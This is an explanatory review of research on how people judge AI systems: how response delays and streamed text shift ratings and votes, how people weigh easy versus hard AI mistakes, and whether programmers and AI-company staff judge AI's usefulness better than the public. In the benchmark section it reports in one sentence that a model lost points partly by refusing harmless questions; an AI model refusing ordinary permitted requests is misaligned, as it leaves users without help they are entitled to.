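*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies of response time, with 1,928 participants. In one, 486 people imagined a colleague or an algorithm predicting how well products would sell. They read that each prediction had come quickly or slowly, in phrases such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated its accuracy from 1 to 7.

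| Who made the prediction | Average rating when quick | Average rating when slow |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| An algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness made the colleague seem much more accurate and the algorithm slightly less so. Efendić and colleagues attribute this to how difficult the task seems for each. Most participants (81%) thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They believed that a slow colleague and a slow algorithm had both put in more effort, but they took effort as a sign of accuracy only in the colleague.

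This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it hurts. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that people may suspect a bug. In two smaller studies, they told participants whether each prediction was easy or difficult. Slow predictions seemed more accurate than quick ones when the task was difficult. But slowness still helped people more than algorithms, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

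Repeated delays lowered ratings more than a single delay did. Another 236 participants each saw 12 football predictions from one algorithm, either all described as quick or all described as slow. The quick algorithm's rating was 0.44 points higher than the slow one's after the first prediction and 0.78 points higher after the last.

In the final study, 200 people chose three football predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. The researchers randomly assigned each prediction a stated time, about one to three seconds for quick ones and 11 to 13 for slow ones. Participants made 63.5% of their choices from the quick predictions, compared with about 50% if speed had made no difference. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league. It didn't reduce participants' earnings on average, because the quick predictions were just as likely to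 be right. A preference for speed would do harm if a delay made people reject a good algorithm for a worse adviser. In another of the studies, slow predictions did make people somewhat more willing to consult a colleague instead.

These participants only read about delays, but an actual wait gives people time to think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Barber, Karahalios and colleagues (2019) had people do simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm responded more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, some said they had used the time to compare their own estimate with the algorithm's. A delay can therefore help people tell good algorithms from bad ones, whether it makes an algorithm look better or worse overall.

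### A pause before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied how long chatbot users waited for a reply. The 240 participants used GPT-4o for writing tasks or for advice, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. Each reply began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then streamed at the same pace for everyone.

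People who waited 2 seconds for an answer rated it as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated it as less useful than the 9-second group did. But the delay didn't significantly affect how much participants trusted the information, which is closer to a judgment of accuracy. It also didn't change how many prompts they sent.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

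In spoken conversation, by contrast, a shorter pause made AI characters look better. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. A language model produced the replies, which began after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters waited in silence, participants rated those who took 6.5 seconds as less competent than those who took 1.5. Asked afterwards for their favorite character, 31 participants named one of the fastest and 11 named one of the slowest.

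The competence rating is hard to interpret because participants had to say whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". A character that stands silent for six seconds is less interactive, even if everything it then says is correct.

The researchers also had some characters fill the pause by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see". This made the reply seem quicker but didn't significantly raise the characters' competence ratings. A loading icon with a sound didn't significantly change how quick the reply seemed or how competent the characters were rated.

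### Credit for visible work

People may also care less about the length of a wait than about what they see during it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments from 2011 in which Buell and Norton had people use simulated travel and dating websites. Some got their results at once, while others first watched a display of the site working, such as a list of the airlines it was searching. Although the results were identical, people who watched the display valued the service more, an effect called the *labor illusion*.

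The display affected how much people valued the service more than the work or the wait did. Changing how many sites it actually searched made no difference. With waits of 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more when they could see the display, but they tended to value it less as the wait grew.

One way a chatbot can show work is to display its "thinking" before it answers. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 234 people, who told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For five seconds before it answered, the chatbot showed one group a statement that it aimed to be empathetic and another group a statement that it aimed to rely on expert knowledge. A third group saw no statement. GPT-4o wrote the advice for all three groups from the same instructions.

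The chatbot seemed warmer with the empathetic statement (4.71 out of 7) than with no statement (4.01). The expert statement raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Competence ratings were 5.58 with the expert statement, 5.29 with the empathetic one and 5.19 with neither, but these differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

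The group that saw no statement also had no five-second pause, so Cox and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from the statement rather than the wait. The empathetic-statement and expert-statement groups both waited, but the empathetic group rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive, so the wording did affect some ratings.

These statements gave no reasons for the advice, whereas some models display their reasoning. Park and colleagues showed people an AI's reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

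A chatbot can also show work by streaming the answer itself. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) gave 297 people short passages to which an AI tool added text. The additions appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute backwards or in random order. At 6,000 words a minute, a sentence appears almost instantly. The researchers rotated the texts among the speeds and expected no difference in how good people thought the writing was.

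People gave the highest quality ratings when text appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. They also found this speed the most comfortable. The effect was small. How the text appeared accounted for about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, and some of that came from the backwards and random displays. Some participants attributed differences in speed to the writing itself. One said the slow version "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power".

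### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in the blind votes on Compar:IA, the French government's arena. The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable, and the site's cost-saving feature unintentionally tested this.

From March 2026, Compar:IA stored models' first answers. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or replayed a stored one. The programmers meant replays to look like normal streaming, with pauses between pieces of text, but a bug shortened the pauses. Half of the replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while a new answer typically took 4.3 seconds.

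The site chose replays more often for some questions and models than for others, so a simple comparison could mislead. Chen and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question and checked that the choice of replays was unrelated to who was asking. They analyzed 1,005 votes that picked a winner instead of declaring a tie. A replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

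New answers might still have been better written than stored ones, so the researchers looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Wording can't explain this gap, because the texts were identical. The site hadn't assigned these appearances entirely at random, so this comparison alone could reflect differences in the visitors or the competing answers, but the random draw makes that unlikely to be the main explanation.

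Voters could also label the answers. Relative to the answer beside it, the same text was 23 points less likely to be labeled "complete" when it appeared at once. It was also 12 points more likely to be labeled "superficial" and 7 points more likely to be labeled "incorrect".

Part of the penalty for replays came from the contrast with an answer that was still being written. When both answers were new, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of them. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay shown with a new answer, but only 1.4 points lower when both answers were replays and neither was streaming.

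Chen and colleagues can't tell why. Visitors may have thought that less work went into an answer that appeared at once, as the labor illusion would suggest. They may have skimmed a block of text that they would have read more carefully as it unfolded. Or they may have suspected, correctly, that the answer was a stock one. The researchers propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace at which text appears, regardless of how much work the model does. If the penalty is smaller among those readers, people were probably judging effort.

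The result may not hold for more demanding questions. A question qualified for a replay only if someone had recently asked the same model the same thing, and ten questions accounted for 62% of the qualifying answers. Many were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France.

### What a vote says about believed capability

Voters may have preferred the streamed answer because it was easier to follow, not because they thought it more accurate or its model more capable. The "incorrect" label is better evidence of what they believed about accuracy, but it shifted by only 7 points, while the share of votes won fell by about 27. Voters could leave the labels blank, so 7 points may understate the change in belief. But they chose the labels along with the vote, and some may have used them to justify a preference they already had.

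Chen and colleagues suggest a better test, in which readers first estimate how likely a specific, checkable claim in the answer is to be correct and then give an overall opinion. If the accuracy of the answers is known, this would also show whether people overestimate an answer when it is streamed or underestimate it when it appears all at once. The votes can't show that, because they only compare one answer with another.

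### When a streamed answer takes longer

To find out whether a longer wait also changes votes, Chen and colleagues used 324,029 Compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new. Long answers take longer to write, and hard questions often need long answers, so comparing fast and slow answers directly would mix up the effects of speed and content. The researchers first worked out how long each model usually took for an answer of a given length. They then estimated the effect of congestion from how slow the model was with other visitors on the same day, since one visitor's hard question can't make the model slow for everyone else.

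The researchers found no clear evidence that slower answers did better or worse in the vote. They estimated that doubling the time an answer took had an effect somewhere between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4. This fits the labor illusion, in which extra time adds nothing once people can see the work.

Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. They asked one in 23% of these conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

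The researchers found a similar pattern in 4,378,514 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users were less likely to send another message after a reply slowed by congestion. But this result came mainly from GPT-3.5, and the estimate for newer models was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

People may stop asking questions because they lost patience, without thinking any less of the model, or because they got the answer they needed. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than the votes are about how capable people think the model is.

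### Which conflicts the kinds of delay can explain

Efendić and colleagues found that participants preferred quick predictions, while Compar:IA's visitors preferred text that took longer to appear. Both results can be right, because a sales forecast is a single number, with nothing to read while it arrives. People can follow a chatbot's answer as it streams, but not when it appears all at once.

Tan and colleagues' result is also compatible with the congestion data. They delayed only the first word, while congestion lengthened the total time to finish the answer. Compar:IA also holds back both answers until both models have begun to write. Visitors can't tell which model caused the delay, so a pause that made an answer seem more thoughtful in the laboratory could hardly help it in the arena.

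The conflict between Tan's chatbot and Maslych's virtual characters is harder to resolve, because both teams delayed the start of the reply. The results may differ because a silence of more than four seconds can feel like a breakdown in spoken conversation, whereas people are used to waiting for text. Or perhaps a long pause looks like a fault when someone is returning a shirt, which takes little thought, but might seem reasonable before career advice. Maslych's participants also met fast and slow characters in turn, while each of Tan's experienced only one delay. Neither study tested these explanations.

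The kind of delay also can't explain why Zhou and colleagues found a small effect and Chen and colleagues a large one, since both compared gradual text with text that appeared almost instantly. The way they measured opinion may matter more. Someone who would rate two answers 5.0 and 4.9 out of 7 barely prefers the first, but if they vote for it, that counts as a full win. Consistent with this, voters on Compar:IA declared fewer ties when one of the answers was a replay. But the penalty was no smaller for long answers, which are less likely to be nearly identical, so votes between near-equal answers may not be the full explanation.

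Outside these experiments, slowness can be a useful cue. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, take longer and often give better answers, so someone may be right to choose a slower model for a hard question. But if a model is slower than usual only because its servers are busy, the delay is unrelated to whether its answer is correct.

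## Whether mistakes on easy tasks count for too much

A mistake is better evidence of an AI's ability than the speed of its answers, which is usually a weak guide to whether they are right. But people may still make too much of a mistake, especially if the task looked easy. A chatbot that solves a hard integral and then miscounts the mugs in a photograph can seem broken, while one that fails the integral seems to have reached its limit. Even if people do react more strongly to mistakes on easy tasks, the reaction may not be justified.

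### Losing confidence in an algorithm

People who see an algorithm make mistakes often abandon it, even when it does better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this habit in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies with 2,367 participants, people predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. For the students, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than a statistical model's, and for the states they were almost twice as large.

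In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's predictions would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In three of the four studies, this was true even of people who had seen the model beat the person. Seeing the person's larger errors didn't significantly reduce how often participants chose the person.

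Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, though. In the first study, participants who hadn't seen its results estimated that about 47% of its predictions would fall within five percentiles of a student's true position. Judging by the bonuses, only about 18% did. Participants who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, so they still overestimated it. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, when their own true figure was about 14%. They should have chosen the model's predictions even by their own estimates, but most of them chose their own.

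In the largest airline study, participants who had seen both sets of results overestimated how often the model was exactly right but underestimated how close it usually came. They thought it would rank 16 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true number was about six. They also thought its predictions were off by 6.5 places on average, when the true figure was 4.4.

High expectations may make errors stand out. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless. Participants in the airline study who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 states exactly right.

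Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the original paper on algorithm aversion, by Dietvorst and colleagues, was about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Other researchers have cited algorithm aversion as if it meant that people dislike algorithms in general, but in Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments, people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues compared a machine's errors with a person's, but did not compare errors on easy tasks with errors on hard ones.

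### Whether people weigh easy mistakes more or just notice them

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, varied whether mistakes fell on easy or hard sentences. Their 225 participants read 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labelled as describing a laptop or a jacket, and said whether they agreed with the label. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy to label, but one about buying "a new cheap one" could describe either product.

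The researchers wrote the labels themselves. Three groups each saw 30 labels with eight mistakes, which were all on easy sentences for one group, all on difficult sentences for another and all on sentences that were impossible to classify for the third. A fourth group saw the same sentences with no mistakes. The researchers didn't tell participants which labels were wrong, which sentences were hard or whether a machine had done the labelling.

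| Where the mistakes were | Labels that were right | Labels participants agreed with | Labels participants later thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| None | 100% | 89% | 82% |

Easy mistakes lowered participants' estimates of accuracy the most, but not by too much. Eight mistakes in 30 should lower an estimate by 27 percentage points. Compared with the group that saw no mistakes, easy mistakes lowered it by 16 points, difficult ones by 9 and impossible ones by 4. By this measure, all three kinds counted for too little. The difficult and impossible ones counted for less than the easy ones because people often missed them, tending to accept the label when they weren't sure.

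The group that saw easy mistakes estimated that 66% of the labels were correct, when 73% were. Their estimate was low because they had also rejected about three correct labels on the ambiguous sentences. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more readily when people form an overall opinion. But the figures can be explained without this, since the group had agreed with 64% of the labels, close to their later estimate of 66%.

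*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments that raise the same problem. Participants were less willing to rely on an algorithm after a blatant mistake, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize, than after an equally wrong one that was harder to spot. This also held for a language model on a reasoning task. If some participants missed the subtler mistakes, they would have reacted this way even if they gave equal weight to every mistake they noticed.

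The participants avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues thought people were harsher on machines, but part of what they saw may be how people react to obvious mistakes by anyone.

### Bidding to use an AI that fails on simple diagrams

To find out whether people give extra weight to mistakes on easy tasks, researchers have to make sure that people also notice mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did this with an AI tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. Each of 577 US adults watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. One, three or five of the attempts failed, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants guessed each result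 before seeing it, then saw a summary at the end that included the error rate.

They then bid real money to use the tool on eight new diagrams. If the tool produced the right diagram from a participant's instructions, the participant earned $0.50. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule it's best to bid exactly what the chance is worth to you. Bidding less can make you miss a good deal, and bidding more can make you overpay. For someone who cares only about average winnings:

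bid = chance of success × $0.50

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

When the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of success implied by participants' bids fell by only 12 points. Participants may also have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write good instructions, so the bids don't show exactly what they believed about the tool.

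Average bids were similar whether the errors were on simple diagrams ($0.23) or complex ones ($0.25), and the gap could easily be due to chance. It was no wider when there were several errors. But the experiment can't rule out a true difference of about three cents, which is as much as bids fell when the number of errors rose from one to three.

The researchers had also predicted that easy errors would lower bids at least as much as hard errors did when there were two more of the hard ones, with an allowance of five cents. This held for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three. The successful test means little, because two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, which the allowance would cover even if easy and hard errors counted the same.

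Errors on easy tasks did lower people's stated expectations more than errors on hard tasks, by 0.09 points on a survey scale. This difference is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in that direction alone. The survey also included statements about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", so people may have become slightly more doubtful about AI without valuing this tool any less. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard tasks.

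### Why the maths experiment gave a different result

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on human projection, by contrast, ChatGPT's failure on a very easy maths problem lowered forecasts about 6 points more than its failure on a very hard one. Those participants saw only one result, so they had to guess a lot from it. Someone who has seen seven of ten attempts succeed has less to guess.

The two teams also asked about different tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux always asked for a forecast on a hard problem. Anthis and colleagues averaged each person's bids over simple and complex diagrams. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones could sensibly bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged. Comparing bids separately for simple and complex diagrams would show whether this happened.

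Anthis and colleagues have another explanation. The attempts ran in order of difficulty, so it was easy to see where the tool failed. People may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can learn it, just as they don't mind that a calculator can't hold a conversation. They propose linking the errors to something less visible, such as unusual characters in the labels, to see if that puts people off. Predictability could also explain why strange answers from the parenting chatbot in an earlier experiment drove people away, since parents had no obvious way to predict the next one.

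### How much one easy mistake should change your mind

In the earlier example of a teacher judging a new pupil, strong pupils failed 2% of easy problems and weak pupils failed 20%, so after one failure on an easy problem, there was only a 9% chance that the pupil was strong.

Now suppose that a strong AI fails an easy task 10% of the time and a weak one 14% of the time. If you start with even odds, one failure leaves a 10 / (10 + 14) = 42% chance that the AI is strong, so it should barely change your mind. It would take about seven independent failures to shift the odds as much as the pupil's single failure did. Someone who judges the AI by the human failure rates will therefore be far too sure that it is weak.

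These AI failure rates are invented, but Kelly and colleagues report real ones for a test made up of questions that most people find easy. The table assumes that you are using one of two systems, think each is equally likely, and have just seen the system get one of these questions wrong.

| The two possibilities | How often each fails | Chance that you are using the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak pupil (invented) | 2% or 20% | 9% |
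| Strong or weak AI (invented) | 10% or 14% | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon | 2.2% or 3.2% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.2% or 31.3% | 7% |

How much a mistake on an easy task should count therefore depends on what you already know about the model. If you know you are using one of the best models, a mistake is little help in working out which one it is. But it is a strong sign of a weak model when you are using a free app and have no idea which model it runs.

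These failure rates measure only how well a model answers easy questions. When a person fails an easy question, that suggests they will fail hard ones too, but the same inference is much less safe for AI. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst on questions about arithmetic and following rules and best on questions about pictures, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, models tended to be less accurate on the kinds that people answered more accurately (a correlation of −0.64). People and models were given partly different questions, so only the ranking of the kinds by accuracy is comparable. Still, a model's failure to read a shop sign is poor evidence that it can't do algebra.

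### Why easy mistakes still matter for reliability

For work such as reading thousands of receipts, people need to know how often an AI makes mistakes on easy tasks, not whether it can do algebra. A system that gets 98% of receipts right will get 20 in every thousand wrong, and the owner won't know which 20.

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure this. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. To pass a group, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models, which scored 96% to 98% on a single try, passed 86% of the groups on average.

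If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. The models did better than this because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Still, small differences in accuracy grew into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when it had to be right every time, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

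A single mistake is a poor guide to which other questions a model will get wrong. In most groups where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that miscounts the mugs in one photograph may still be able to count them in others, but a user who has seen it count them correctly in three photographs shouldn't assume that it will get the fourth right.

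The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. Individual people working without tools got only 91% of the original questions right, even though the team had already dropped any question that more than one of four people missed. On a single try, the best models made fewer mistakes than a typical person on questions the researchers had chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. People's mistakes seem less alarming because we blame them on haste or inattention.

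A mistake by one model is also weak evidence about the others. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested 11 strong models on questions about pictures. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, 261 were solved by all 11 models, and only two were missed by nine or more. However, Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed the same question. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Their method of choosing questions probably made shared failures more common.

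### From miscounted letters to miscounted mugs

Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts about AI's simplest mistakes, then wrote new questions that were easy to explain, that anyone could answer, and that would make a model's failure look absurd. These qualities make people share a failure even if it isn't typical.

One of the best-known failures is miscounting the letters in a common word. Language models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so the input doesn't directly show a word's spelling. A model can get around this by spelling out the word before it counts, which takes extra reasoning.

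The best models have probably overcome most of this problem. The closest category in the test by Kelly and colleagues covers arithmetic, sorting, and reversing or editing strings of text. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly every time in 98% of the question groups in this category. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did about as well when it reasoned at length, but scored only 55% with little reasoning. The small model GPT-6 Luna scored 30% even at its highest setting. People who use a small or fast model may still see mistakes that the best models rarely make. People make such mistakes too. Three of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence.

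People also like to show chatbots failing on altered riddles. If someone asks whether a kilo of feathers weighs as much as two kilos of steel, a model might answer yes, because the familiar version of the riddle has one kilo of each. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of wrong answers, less than 1% of all the answers they collected, to models solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. Some people accepted false premises too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

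Mistakes with pictures have lasted longer. They made up 73% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects alone made up 23%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. More reasoning hardly helps here, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistency on picture questions only from 67% to 70%. Someone who decided a few years ago that AI can't count would probably now be wrong about the best models counting letters in a word, but would still have some reason to check an AI's count of the mugs in a photograph.

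## Whether experts judge AI better than the public

Expertise in a subject, work at an AI company and heavy use of chatbots ought to improve a person's judgment of AI, but each can also mislead. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a lease can check the answer against the law, but may assume that AI can't do work that took years to learn. An engineer at an AI company has watched models improve from the inside, but may know nothing about leases and may generalize from programming, where AI has improved especially fast. Someone who uses chatbots all day has seen far more of their answers than most people have, but may have accepted hundreds of wrong ones without noticing.

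### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the tasks took about two hours each.

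Before each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take them with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmers could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The researchers also described the study to 88 experts in economics and machine learning, some of them from leading AI companies, and paid them more for better forecasts.

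| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |

With so few programmers, the measured effect is imprecise, with a margin of error from 2% more time to 39% more. Even the low end of that range is far from a 20% saving. Knowing about AI didn't help either, since the machine-learning experts were further off than the programmers.

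The programmers misjudged how AI affected the time a task took, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. The times they forecast for each task correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

Experience didn't correct the programmers' estimates, probably because they did each task only once. A programmer who finishes a task in 100 minutes with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. The measured effect implies about 84 minutes on average, while the programmers' own estimate implies 125. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent that time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work, and were idle slightly more. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may also have made it feel faster.

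People can judge an AI accurately and still misjudge how much time it saves them. These programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they knew that much of its code wasn't good enough. They may have judged the code well but underestimated how much time they spent asking for it, reading it and fixing it.

AI also had less to contribute because they were already experts. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, and Becker and colleagues think AI could well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code. An expert who hears how much AI helps beginners and expects the same benefit will be disappointed.

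### What METR's later studies found

The slowdown itself is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks and the new ones took 4% less, though in both groups the true effect could have been zero.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

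The programmers may have been right about which tasks AI would speed up most, even if they misjudged by how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This is only weak evidence, because the estimates come from the same incomplete set of tasks.

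Newer models help more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

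The finding that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work still stands, but it depends heavily on the first trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it knew of no other study that had measured both AI's effect in real work and what the same people believed that effect was. There is therefore little evidence on whether doctors, lawyers or mathematicians make the same mistake.

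The median worker in that survey thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more *valuable* it made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both can be true, because workers may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, when the project hardly needed one.

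METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's best guess is that the first trial had taught them to distrust their impressions, which made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. At the other extreme, seven people claimed in at least two answers that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative.

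A programmer can also judge their own speed correctly but misjudge the company's. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding became more productive, but only part of the gain reached the finished software. When programmers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back, and the programmer who wrote it faster may see little of that extra work.

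### Why Anthropic's staff expect more than the public

People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026).

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could take over 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
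| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives more detail. The 10,980 adults belonged to an online panel that anyone can join, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. Only the public could choose "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, which would not narrow the gap.

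One explanation is that the staff have better information. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The same employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic conducted this research on itself, but the research relies partly on records of output, not just on how productive people felt.

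Progress doesn't necessarily grow as much as output. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

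METR also sent a team to examine Anthropic's internal evidence for 11 weeks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

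Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Some staff therefore know things that the public doesn't. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it, so access to it would not by itself justify great confidence about 2030.

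The other explanation is that the staff were not neutral to begin with. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and those who work there gain if it succeeds. Their enthusiasm could have come before any inside information.

The survey found that staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do now, which fits neither explanation well. If staff had a habit of rating AI highly, they should have rated current models higher than the public did, and if they knew much more about current models, their answers should have differed from the public's. The disagreement seems to be about how fast AI will improve. Staff may have learned to expect rapid progress by watching it, or they may have joined because they already expected it.

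Different jobs can explain part of the gap. Employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030 on average, while staff expected 75%. A nurse and a programmer can both be right about their own work. The reported time savings are harder to accept at face value because METR found this kind of self-report to be badly wrong in 2025, although the tools have since become much better.

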